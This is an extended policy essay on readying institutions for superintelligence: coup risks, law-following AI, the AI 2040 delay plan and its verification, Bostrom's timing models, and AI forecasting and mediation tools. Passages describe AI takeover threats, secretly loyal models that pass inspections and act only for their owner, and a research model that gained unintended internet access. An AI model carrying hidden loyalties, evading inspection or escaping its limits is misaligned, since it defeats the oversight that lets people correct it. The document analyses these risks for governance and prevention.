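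The second theorem says that markets can reach any efficient outcome, including the best one, if the government first redistributes wealth appropriately. Ord pointed out that reaching the best outcome often depends mostly on the redistribution, which might have to be radical. The other participant agreed, and restated the proposal as markets, measures against market failure, and redistribution through taxes. On this view, people should try these tools before designing new institutions from scratch.

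The minimal standard requires a government able and willing to tax whoever owns the AI. To explain why a democratic government would do so, Goldstein and Salib use selectorate theory, which predicts how leaders spend money from the number of supporters they need. Suppose a ruler has $1 billion to spend on staying in power. If he depends on 100 generals, he can give each of them $10 million. If he depends on ten million voters, he can give each only $100, and he will win more support by spending the money on clean water worth $300 to each person.

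A ruler with a loyal army of robots may no longer need the voters or the generals. The theory that explained why democracies provide clean water then predicts that he will keep the money for himself. Goldstein and Salib reply that AI agents may have goals of their own, so a ruler would have to bargain with them as he does with people. But this is reassuring only if developers fail to make AI loyal. If they succeed, the minimal standard depends entirely on preventing the wrong people from controlling loyal AI.

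### How AI could make a coup easier

In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Officers of Alpha, an elite KGB unit, refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Most people who try to seize power risk the same kind of refusal, because they need soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the country running.

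In *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how AI could remove the problem. They describe three main dangers and recommend safeguards against each.

| Danger | How it could work | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Open loyalty to a leader | A president replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally | Require AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, and divide command over military AI |
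| Secret loyalty | An insider trains an AI to serve him while it appears to serve the public, and later systems inherit the flaw | Have independent teams inspect models, and adopt security rules that bind even senior executives |
| Exclusive access | A few people at an AI company use its best systems to plan, hack and persuade | Give several independent groups access, and make the company report how it uses its computing power |

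A coup might not need a fully automated army, because small forces have often taken power when the rest of the military stood aside. Secret loyalty in AI models may be the hardest danger to guard against, because a compromised model could behave perfectly in every inspection and act only when its owner needs it.

The forum post *Mythos and AI-enabled coups* argues that Anthropic's model Mythos already makes some kinds of coup more plausible, because fewer people would have to cooperate to cause targeted disruption. Disrupting a country is still much easier than governing it, and a group that shut down a ministry's computers would then need people to obey it, unless it had loyal AI officials to take their place.

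These safeguards make even the minimal standard demanding. A country would need inspectors who understand the models, courts that can order a powerful company to allow inspections, and a military that accepts limits on its commanders. It would need all of them before AI systems could replace soldiers and officials, which may be well before superintelligence.

### AI systems that obey the law

Human soldiers and clerks have a legal duty to refuse certain orders. Legal scholars led by Cullen O'Keefe proposed a similar duty for AI agents in 2025. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) restates the proposal, saying that developers should design advanced agents to reject illegal actions even when those actions would serve the people the agents work for. An AI official designed this way would refuse a minister's order to remove opposition supporters from the electoral register.

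The argument draws on the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. Agency law rests on the assumption that agents are themselves obliged to obey the law, so an employer cannot profit by having someone else do the illegal work. An AI that obeyed its owner but had no such obligation would break this assumption.

One practical advantage of the proposal is that people do not have to agree on justice first. A conservative and a socialist could both accept an AI that follows the laws their parliament has passed, since each can try to change those laws. The proposal also gives an AI more definite guidance than an instruction to act well.

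Having AI follow the law works badly if someone takes control of the law itself. In March 1933, the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without it. Stormtroopers surrounded the building during the vote, and the Communist deputies were under arrest or in hiding. A law-following AI would have had to judge whether the vote was valid. If it had decided that it was, it would have helped the dictatorship from then on. Developers would therefore have to tell AI systems how to treat emergency powers, disputed elections and orders that a court has not yet reviewed.

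Laws written for humans may also fail to cover what AI can do. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that some actions are harmless when a person takes them but damaging at superhuman speed or scale. For example, large numbers of AI agents might learn to evade the rules against manipulating financial markets. Many laws also depend on intent, and it is unclear how to apply that to software. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) calls it reckless to wait for a solution and naive to assume that the legal order will adapt by itself. Law-following AI makes good laws more important, because it would enforce bad ones just as reliably.

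An army of AI systems that refuses every order to violate the constitution would protect a democracy from a president who gave such orders. But if nobody could amend it, the same army would lock in the constitution's mistakes, even if voters wanted to correct them.

### Could any society meet the demanding standard?

No large country has come close to full agreement about political justice. If superintelligence arrives within a decade or two, this demanding standard will almost certainly not be met, and someone who insists on it will have little advice about what to do instead.

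A defender can ask only for agreement on a few constitutional essentials rather than on justice as a whole. Most citizens might accept that nobody should hold power permanently and that everyone should have some share of the wealth AI creates, while continuing to argue about tax rates. The defender can also treat justice as a direction to move in, much as Bostrom and his co-authors do with their arrows. Both replies make the standard more useful but bring it closer to the middle one.

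A harder objection is that people might meet the standard and still be wrong. If an AI had permanently enforced Britain's voting laws of 1825, women and most men there would still have no vote. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a future in which AI systems continue to enforce the values their designers wrote into them in 2026, even though those values no longer match what people value by 2050. A society that takes more care to make its institutions permanent will suffer more from whatever it failed to understand when it built them.

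One reply is to fix only the procedures for making and changing laws, and leave the laws themselves open. Finnveden and his co-authors note that some kinds of stability may be crucial if people want democracy to survive. But procedures can also go wrong, as "one person, one vote" would if AI systems that can copy themselves had votes. Goldstein and Salib suggest capping the share of votes that AI systems can cast, limiting how quickly they reproduce, or denying votes to any AI that merely does what its owner wants. Nobody drafting a democratic constitution in 1787 would have thought to include such rules, and there are probably other necessary rules that nobody has thought of yet.

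Another reply is to give early institutions an expiry date, as the founders of Intelsat did. This helps only if the institution actually expires. A temporary authority can also reach lock-in escape velocity, because its leaders could use their first ten years to arrange a renewal. A safer design would leave renewal to a body that the leaders neither appoint nor pay, and would automatically end their control over any AI enforcement systems unless that body renewed the authority.

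### What each standard requires in practice

| Standard | What must be in place first | What can wait | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demanding | Broad agreement on constitutional essentials, and institutions that satisfy them | Detailed policies | People do not agree in time, or agree on a mistake |
| Middle | Working elections and courts, expiry dates for new powers, and limits on irreversible acts | Deciding what the best future would be | Someone who gains by moving first ignores the limits |
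| Minimal | Safeguards against coups, and taxes and competition law that work on AI companies | Most other reforms | Problems grow faster than legislatures can respond |

Whichever standard it adopted, the country with fair elections and many poor children could start by preventing any president, general or company from gaining sole control of powerful AI, since a successful coup would defeat all three plans. To meet the minimal standard, it would also have to make sure it could tax an AI company that had become richer than the state, and break it up if necessary. The US government took about four and a half years, from 1906 to 1911, to win its lawsuit to break up Standard Oil, so the country might want to write the new rules beforehand.

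The middle standard would add expiry dates for emergency powers and AI contracts, a ban on permanent claims in space, and public access to good AI advice. These measures would be a relatively small burden if superintelligence turned out to be decades away. The demanding standard would also require voters to settle their argument about child poverty, which they have presumably been trying to settle for years, or at least agree on the principles for settling it.

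## Should superintelligence be delayed until institutions are ready?

A society that cannot prepare in time could try to delay superintelligence. The most detailed proposal is Plan A, a year-by-year scenario in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026). The project is a small American nonprofit whose earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, ended in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) stress in their launch post for *AI 2040* that Plan A is a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but a deal between the United States and China delays it until 2040.

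### How Plan A would work

The two countries make the deal in 2029 and pause all new training of AI models while they set up inspections. Other countries soon join. Training resumes in 2030, but companies have to publish nearly all their research, including the values they try to give their models. Since nobody can keep an advantage secret, dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. By 2035 AI matches the best human experts in every field, and governments stop raising its capabilities so that people can use it to work on alignment. Regulators allow a careful advance to superintelligence only in 2040.

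Neither country has to trust the other. Software is easy to copy and hide, but training a leading model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, and few factories can make them. According to a brief from the United Nations (2025), a single company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, describes how the checks would work:

1. Companies declare their chips. The first to do so are those that have bought the equivalent of more than 10,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that serves as a unit of computing power. Within a year, the count covers every company with more than 0.001% of the world's total.
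2. Each country sends inspectors to the other's data centres, and analysts compare the declarations with sales records and satellite images.
3. Engineers fit the data centres with devices that show whether anyone is training a new model. Existing models can go on serving customers.
4. Governments offer money and an amnesty to people who come forward about undeclared chips.

Inspectors could begin counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, estimates in his explanation of it, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), that the monitoring devices would take another year or two to develop. The first hardware would cost several billion dollars, far less than companies already spend on data centres.

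Inspectors would not find everything. Alexander assumes China could hide 1.5% of its computing power and use it to build military AI. The AI Futures Project calculates that such a programme would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

The plan also has to deal with open cheating. The world would have far more computing power by the 2030s, so if the deal collapsed, a new race would be even faster than the one it had stopped. Under the project's proposal, "mutually assured compute destruction", China builds its new data centres in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia. If the deal breaks down, the United States and Canada move to seize the Chinese centres, and China destroys them first. The American centres in Mongolia face the same threat. A country that cheats therefore loses most of what it would need to win the race. The proposal is clever, but it demands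 a lot from Canada and Mongolia, and both great powers would have to carry out the threat during a crisis.

### What governments would do with the extra years

Much of the delay is for alignment research, but governments also have much to do. Each country regulates its own companies while the others check its work. Public research lets outsiders check AI models for secret loyalties, which could make a coup easier. Governments agree to limit economic growth so that neither side can outgrow and then overpower the other. The US government sells permits for computing power and robots and distributes most of the proceeds. Each American adult receives $45,000 in 2032 and about $1 million in 2035. People elsewhere receive an average of $1,200 and $9,000 in the same years, which the project calls a concession to political reality rather than a fair division.

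Plan A gives institutions ten more years before superintelligence, but it also gives them more to cope with in those years than any government has faced. In its scenario, the American economy grows by about 50% in 2032 alone, and most people lose their jobs over the following years. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, whom Hamamoto quotes, considers growth that fast close to fantasy. But some of the upheaval would come even under a stricter deal. Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's executive director, argued in an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that AI frozen at its present level would still change society over 20 years as much as the internet did.

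The delay ends around 2040, when people are very confident that their AI systems are aligned and hand over what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer" of government. Presidents and legislatures still make everyday policy, but AI controls the nuclear missiles and refuses to launch them for someone attempting a coup. As AI takes over more equipment and institutions, people eventually lose the ability to shut it all down. AI then becomes an irremovable authority on the ladder of reliance described earlier, at least over the use of force. The AI Futures Project wants the delay partly to make this handover safe.

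### The plan's weakest assumptions

According to Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, the project's individual authors give Plan A a 3–15% chance of happening and estimate about a 48% chance that the deal would collapse or suffer serious damage within ten years. If that risk were constant, it would be a little over 6% a year, and the deal would have slightly less than an even chance of lasting intact from 2029 to 2040.

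Friedman objects that a scenario cannot test a policy if it assumes the political transformation the policy needs. This is a fair criticism of the first step, in which an American president chooses to give up a lead. The project explains in more detail why China would accept. China is behind, so an enforced tie would suit it, and its leaders also worry about unemployment and losing control of AI. The authors are least sure about how American government should change during the delay, a question they describe as outside their expertise. This is the most important gap in the plan for anyone who wants the delay so that institutions can prepare.

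Eli Lifland, one of the authors, compared the plans by assuming that someone attempts each one starting in early 2029. He has little confidence in the exact numbers.

| Plan | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Chance of a great future | Authors' odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified slowdown with China (Plan A) | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| American regulation alone | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
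| Near-full-speed race | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

By these estimates, even the preferred plan fails to prevent a takeover more than a quarter of the time. The case for it depends on the alternatives being worse, so people who think a race would probably go well will not find the table persuasive.

### Prohibition until conditions are met

Some campaigners want a ban instead of a timetable. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025), whose signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. In the Time article *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urges governments to act now rather than wait for another warning.

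Lifting a ban when conditions are met, rather than on a set date, has the advantage that researchers who have not solved alignment by 2040 would not be under pressure to claim they had. Plan A allows for this too, since governments may extend its pause indefinitely. The two conditions in the *Statement* are vague, however. Somebody has to decide how many scientists make a consensus and whether a poll, a referendum or a vote in parliament shows public support. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October 2026 poll in which 64% of Americans said that AI was developing too fast and only 8% said too slowly. This is good evidence that a slowdown is popular, but it does not show what would persuade those people to lift a ban.

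The conditions also omit most of what earlier sections counted as institutional readiness. A government could meet both and still have no safeguard against a president with a loyal robot army. A supporter of the middle standard might add a third condition, such as effective limits on who can command powerful AI.

The AI Futures Project also considered an indefinite halt, Plan S, and thinks it might be better than Plan A. A halt is simpler, so regulators who do not understand AI are less likely to bungle it. The project prefers Plan A mainly because it expects a halt to collapse within a decade or so. The race would then resume with alignment researchers having learned less than under Plan A, because they would have had only older models to study. The choice depends on how long rivals can keep an agreement and on how much researchers need advanced AI to make advanced AI safe.

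### Pacing the frontier

A third approach is to keep improving AI, but more slowly. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary (Fortune, 2026). Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, signed it, and in September he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that work on preventing harm can keep up (Amodei, 2026). One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer.

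This was a change from an earlier essay, in which Amodei argued that if companies in democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would continue, and that he saw no way to persuade them to stop. He still does not propose stopping. He expects progress under his plan to seem fast, and, unlike the AI Futures Project, he rejects handover. In November he published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes principles for legislation and lists steps that Anthropic is taking voluntarily.

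Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably to the first essay. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should have any right to regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive called for everyone to slow down. A rule that slowed every company equally would protect that lead. This is a good reason to have legislators decide how fast development goes, though it does not make the proposal wrong.

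In August 2026 the AI Futures Project published tentative options for slowing AI development through American law, which Hamamoto summarises. Companies might have to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers, or automate AI research only with models that are at least nine months old. In September Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee that leading companies spend about half their computing power on AI research and development, and recommended cutting this to about 10%.

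That would be a one-time fivefold cut. If a company's total computing power tripled every year, the amount used for research would return to its old level in about a year and a half. Legislators would need to lower the limit repeatedly, or cap the amount of research computing rather than its share, to get the decade intended in Plan A.

### What companies and governments did in 2026

Companies have paused some AI development, but only for days or weeks. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026). OpenAI also paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company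 now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Anthropic has also delayed training, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (November 2026).

These pauses show that a leading company can stop without collapsing, and that even eleven days can be useful to people who know what they need to fix. But OpenAI was repairing its own containment and chose when to stop and restart. No court, regulator or rival had time to use the pause.

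Diplomacy has moved more slowly. By mid-September, fear of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). After the summit, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). In Shenzhen in November, the two leaders agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how this would work, and that Washington was tightening its restrictions on Chinese companies at the time.

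Nobody has agreed to declare any chips or admit any inspectors, but Chinese and Western researchers are at least studying verification together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, one such team (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) drew on past cooperation between the two countries to examine what verification could and could not achieve. Plan A gives governments until 2029 to get from joint research like this to inspections, but Kokotajlo himself puts even odds on AI research being fully automated by the end of 2028.

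### The people who die while others wait

About 62 million people, or 0.75% of the world's population, die each year. If superintelligence could cure most diseases and slow ageing, each year of delay would mean failing to prevent most of those deaths. Bostrom, whose 2014 book persuaded many people to worry about superintelligence, now makes this argument for haste. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) says that building it is less like playing Russian roulette than like having risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, in this case mortality. Two other writers had warned that if anyone builds AGI, everyone will die. Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies" (quoted in Clark 2026, *Import AI 445*).

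To see why he tolerates so much risk, suppose that people now have 40 years left on average and that superintelligence would give them 1,000. A person who wanted only to maximise her expected lifespan would then prefer building it to never building it, as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 96%.

Few people propose never building it, however, so the more useful comparison is between building it now and building it later. Let *p* be the risk that superintelligence kills everyone if people launch it today, *q* the risk if they launch it in a year, and *d* the share of people who die during that year. If they launch now, the share who can expect to survive is 1 − *p*. If they wait, it is (1 − *d*)(1 − *q*). Waiting is better when

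*p* − *q* > *d*(1 − *q*).

If the annual death rate (*d*) is 0.75% and the risk of catastrophe is small, a year's delay has to cut that risk by about 0.75 percentage points to be worthwhile for people now alive. If the risk is 20%, a cut of about 0.6 points is enough, because some of the people who die while waiting would have died in the catastrophe anyway. If superintelligence would prevent only half of all deaths, the threshold falls by about half.

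The best delay then depends on how quickly safety research reduces the risk. The table starts with a 20% risk and shows the best delay for people now alive, depending on how long each halving of the risk takes.

| Time for research to halve the risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | About 4 years | 1% |
| 5 years | About 10 years | 5% |
| 10 years | About 10 years | 10% |
| 20 years | About 3 years | 18% |
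| 30 years | None | 20% |

A long delay makes sense when safety research moves at a moderate pace. If the research is very fast, it soon removes most of the danger, and further waiting gains little. If it is very slow, each year of delay saves fewer people than die because of the wait.

Bostrom's models also allow for people who care less about the distant future, and for the possibility that the five-hundredth year of a life is worth less than the fiftieth. Both make a gamble on a very long life less attractive. There is more reason to hurry if life would be much better after superintelligence, or if the people who are worst off get extra weight. Bostrom finds that high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. Under many assumptions, though, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".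 A late pause makes sense if researchers learn fastest once they have the dangerous system to study. Plan A's main pause also comes late, but lasts five years.

In the model, whether a race is better than a delay depends on the estimated risk of AI takeover. The comparison here assumes that every takeover kills everybody and that, at today's death rate, about 7% of people now alive would die during a ten-year delay. On Lifland's estimates, the expected share of people now alive who would survive is 25% in a race and about 67% (0.72 × 0.93) under Plan A. Ryan Greenblatt, the plan's co-author most optimistic about a race, gives it a 55% chance of avoiding takeover, still below 67%. But for someone who puts the risk of a race at 5%, a ten-year delay would lose more of the people now alive than it saved, even if it made superintelligence perfectly safe. Most of the disagreement between Bostrom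 and the AI Futures Project could therefore come from different estimates of the danger rather than different ethics.

Waiting would also do less harm if medicine improved in the meantime. In Plan A, AI is as good as the best human doctors and biologists by 2035, and Bostrom accepts that a treatment for ageing developed before superintelligence would justify a much longer wait. Averages also leave out differences between age groups. An 80-year-old in a rich country has about a 5% chance of dying within a year and a 20-year-old about 0.1%, so grandparents might reasonably want to launch superintelligence when their grandchildren would rather wait.

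The same calculation can include preparing institutions. Suppose that a year spent on safeguards against coups would cut the risk of a permanent dictatorship by two percentage points, and that people consider living under such a dictatorship half as bad as dying. The year's delay would then be as valuable as cutting the risk of death by one percentage point, which is above the threshold. If legislators passed no safeguards that year, the delay would not bring this benefit, and 62 million people would still have died.

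### Counting future generations

Bostrom's calculation in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* covers only people who are already alive. In a note at the start of the paper, he explains that he had planned a second analysis, about minimising the risk to humanity as a whole, but left it out because of length. He adds that anyone who wants to know the best date all things considered would have to take such factors into account.

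Counting future lives can change the answer enormously. Some people now living would die because of a year's delay, but a catastrophe would also prevent everyone who might have come after them. If *k* is the number of future lives at stake for each person alive today, and all lives count equally, the cut in risk needed to justify a year's delay falls from *d* to about *d*/(1 + *k*). The last column adds a 0.1% chance each year that something else, such as an engineered pandemic, wipes out humanity during the delay when superintelligence could have prevented it.

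| Future lives per person alive today | Cut in risk needed, in percentage points | With a 0.1% yearly risk from other causes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 0.00075 | 0.10 |

If a thousand future lives are at stake for each present one, almost any improvement in safety justifies a year's delay, provided nothing else threatens humanity during that year. If something does, the delay must reduce the risk from superintelligence by more than about the risk from that other threat over the same year. Even someone who cares mostly about future generations should therefore not want to wait forever. Alexander makes a similar point about nuclear war and pandemics, and concludes that the right delay is decades rather than centuries.

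Many people would not count all lives equally. Some philosophers think that failing to create a happy person harms nobody, and if they are right, the first row applies. Voters usually give their descendants some weight, but much less than a thousand times the weight of everyone alive today. Even if future people together count only as much as everyone alive today, the threshold halves.

Someone could care only about people alive today and still disagree with Bostrom. The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom, who is 58, calls Bostrom's paper a case for accelerationism, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. He worries, among other things, that an AI catastrophe will kill him before he turns 65.

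### Rivals who do not stop, and years that go to waste

All these calculations assume that waiting would postpone superintelligence, but if one country waits alone, a less careful rival may get there first. Suppose a year's delay would cut a country's own risk of catastrophe from 20% to 15%, but a rival's system would carry a 40% risk. Waiting would then help only if the chance of the rival getting there during that year were below about 18%. The AI Futures Project doesn't expect any developer to have much of a lead, so this is a strong objection to long pauses by a single company or country.

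This objection is weaker against short delays, and Kokotajlo thinks it is also weaker against national delays than people assume. Chinese developers learn a lot from American models and methods, so if American companies slowed down, China would have less to copy and would slow down too. He now suggests that the United States regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. This would help while China remained behind, but once it caught up, it would no longer need to copy American work.

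Even if rivals agree to stop, they may waste the time. Alexander considers the collapse of the deal the greatest danger of going too slowly, and cites the nuclear agreement with Iran, which barely lasted two years. Hidden chips also become more dangerous with time, and better methods may eventually let a university laboratory train a system that now requires a data centre the size of a city. A delay therefore can't last indefinitely, and governments that postpone their own deadlines, as the EU did with its AI Act, could easily let it run out before they are ready.

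They would be less likely to do so if the agreement specified the work to be done each year. For example, the signatories could have twelve months to get inspectors into every large data centre, and another twelve to pass laws on who may command military AI and test those laws in court. Any further delay could depend on an independent report that the work was getting done. If the report was unfavourable, the signatories would face an awkward choice. Ending the delay would bring superintelligence to institutions that were still not ready, but extending it would reward the governments that had failed to prepare them.

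## Can AI help institutions get ready in time?

Governments that cannot prepare for superintelligence on their own might do better with help from AI. Systems well short of superintelligence can already forecast events and draft compromises, so institutions could use them now to get ready for harder decisions later. Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt argue for this middle course in Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025). They think perhaps 30% of people working on existential risk (dangers that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects) should already be focusing on such tools.

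### What the tools would do

If a labour ministry knew two years ahead that AI would take over most office work, it could reform unemployment insurance in time. Trusted forecasts could also help rivals agree. In the race described earlier, two countries that each expected to win with 80% probability could not divide the prize in a way that satisfied both. If both trusted a forecaster who gave each a 50% chance, there would be many divisions they could both accept.

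Other tools would check facts or grade other AI systems for truthfulness. They could also trace the consequences of new information. For example, if an epidemiologist halves her estimate of how fast a virus spreads, the software could list every hospital plan that relied on the old figure. People in the field call this kind of work "AI for epistemics", and the AI Futures Project's Plan A includes a supplement on it.

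In negotiations, diplomats look at a handful of possible deals, and AI could examine far more than they can. A treaty with 20 clauses and two options for each has more than a million possible versions, and ten countries can form 1,023 groups that might support one. An AI could estimate how each group would view each version and suggest where to start talking.

Once countries have a draft agreement, each needs to know that the others will comply. Forethought suggests AI arms inspectors that could look around a secret site without leaking what they saw, perhaps by reporting only whether they had found a violation. The host country would have to be sure that the inspectors revealed nothing else, and the other countries would have to be sure that the host had not tampered with them.

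Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt admit that some of these tools could do harm. A small clique could use better coordination to take power and keep it. A government could use tools for making binding promises to make binding threats instead, for example by programming its weapons to strike a neighbour that refused to pay. And countries could commit themselves permanently to a bad agreement before they were wise enough to choose a good one.

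### Why a few months could matter

Companies build most valuable applications fairly soon after they become possible, so Forethought doubts that anyone could bring a major tool forward by decades. Efforts to speed up development might bring the most profitable tools forward by a few weeks and neglected ones by many months or even years.

Even a small gain in speed can matter if it means a safeguard arrives before the danger it is meant to stop. Suppose a laboratory that makes DNA to order is waiting for software that recognises dangerous viruses, while AI models are getting closer to being able to help an amateur design one. The laboratory will refuse the amateur's order if the software is ready first, but if the software comes three months late, an order placed in that time might go through.

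Suppose the dangerous ability is equally likely to arrive at any time in a period of *W* months, and the software will be ready during that period. Finishing the software *m* months sooner, but still within the period, adds *m*/*W* to the chance that it comes first.

| Period in which the danger could arrive | Gain from one month | Gain from three months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8 points | 25 points |
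| 2 years | 4 points | 12.5 points |
| 5 years | 1.7 points | 5 points |
| 10 years | 0.8 points | 2.5 points |

Having the software ready three months earlier is therefore worth ten times as much if the danger will arrive within a single year as it is if the danger could come at any time in a decade. It is worth nothing if the software would have been ready long before the danger anyway, or still won't be ready until long after it.

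Developers can gain time by collecting training data, such as records of decision-makers' mistakes, or by writing tests that show whether a negotiating tool works well. They can also persuade AI companies to spend computing power on the tool. But a tool is no help until people can use it. If a foreign ministry needs nine months to approve a program, cutting that to three helps as much as inventing the program six months sooner, and probably costs much less. This is one reason MacAskill and Moorhouse want officials to have secure access early.

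Some of the effort spent building AI tools for institutions will be wasted. In Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt note that deep learning made earlier translation software obsolete, and they prefer investments such as good datasets, which remain useful when the models change. They think negotiation software is too far from the centre of AI research to speed up dangerous AI much, but that automating one field of research could spill over into others. A single team can build a tool without anyone else's consent, which is an advantage over a slowdown.

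### How good AI forecasts are

Forecasting has the best evidence of any of these uses because forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened. Alexander (2026) explains in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that an AI forecaster is usually a commercial model inside a program that guides it through a long research process. The program might have the model search the news, split the question into parts and collect estimates from other copies of itself.

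AI succeeded in the Metaculus Cup against whoever chose to enter. Metaculus, the forecasting platform that runs the contest, also holds a stricter test that compares bots with professional forecasters. Between January and April 2026, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. A team of ten professionals answered 99 of the same questions, and Metaculus hid their answers from the bots. It then chose the ten bots that had done best on the questions the professionals didn't answer, combined their forecasts, and scored the two teams against each other.

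The score depends on the logarithm of the probability each team gave to what happened. The table's right-hand column shows what the average gap would amount to on a yes-or-no question where the professionals gave the true answer a 50% probability.

| Tournament | Bots' score against professionals | Probability the bots would have given |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 44.7% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 45.7% |
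| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 41.9% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | 40.9% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 49.4% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 49.9% |

The improvement since 2025 is large, but 99 questions are too few to prove that the teams were equal in the spring. The 95% confidence interval ran from a professional lead of 4.87 points to a bot lead of 2.37. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that nine of the ten professionals beat every individual bot in the spring, and four did so in the summer. Wilson also found that combining all 274 bots, instead of the best ten, lowered the score to −12.08. A government should therefore choose a few forecasters with good records rather than ask as many as it can.

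A separate test, ForecastBench, gave a similar result. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptionally good forecasting records. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that the institute last collected the human forecasts in 2024, and that the superforecasters worked largely alone, although they do better in teams. It adds that one older model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had seen, so AI may partly be copying the market. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute concedes that its human baseline is old. The Metaculus comparison is more convincing because its professionals were forecasting at the same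 time as the bots.

Officials usually need conditional forecasts, however. A minister is less interested in whether unemployment will rise than in whether it will rise if she extends benefits. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year earlier. Experts told him that AI had probably improved since then but was still behind the best humans.

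Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead her. Legislatures often extend benefits because a recession has begun, so extensions and unemployment may rise together even if the extensions help. To separate cause from coincidence, an AI could forecast every combination of the factors that might matter. Ten yes-or-no factors make 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a human team but manageable for software. The forecasts are hard to check because history happens only once. Researchers at the institute are therefore using *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one decision and watch what follows.

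Top human and AI forecasters have also underestimated AI progress year after year, and this is the subject that matters most for preparing in time. Alexander notes that in the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, before the year ended. A government that relied on them to decide when to pass an emergency law would probably have passed it too late.

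### AI as a mediator

Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind built an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine and described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a political question. One language model drafts statements that the whole group might accept, and another predicts how strongly each member would endorse them. The members then criticise the most promising draft, and the machine revises it.

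In experiments with 5,734 people in Britain, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The machine's effect on opinions may be more important than this modest lead. According to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*, discussions with the machine reduced disagreement, while discussions without a mediator did not. The researchers found the same pattern in a citizens' assembly whose members reflected the country's population.

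In a later paper, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), Tessler and colleagues put less weight on beating human mediators than on saving time and allowing many groups to deliberate at once. They also report that the machine's first drafts weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, but that after the round of criticism it tended to give the minority too much weight. This may reassure people who fear a mediator will ignore them, but a well-organised minority could exploit it by writing the most criticisms.

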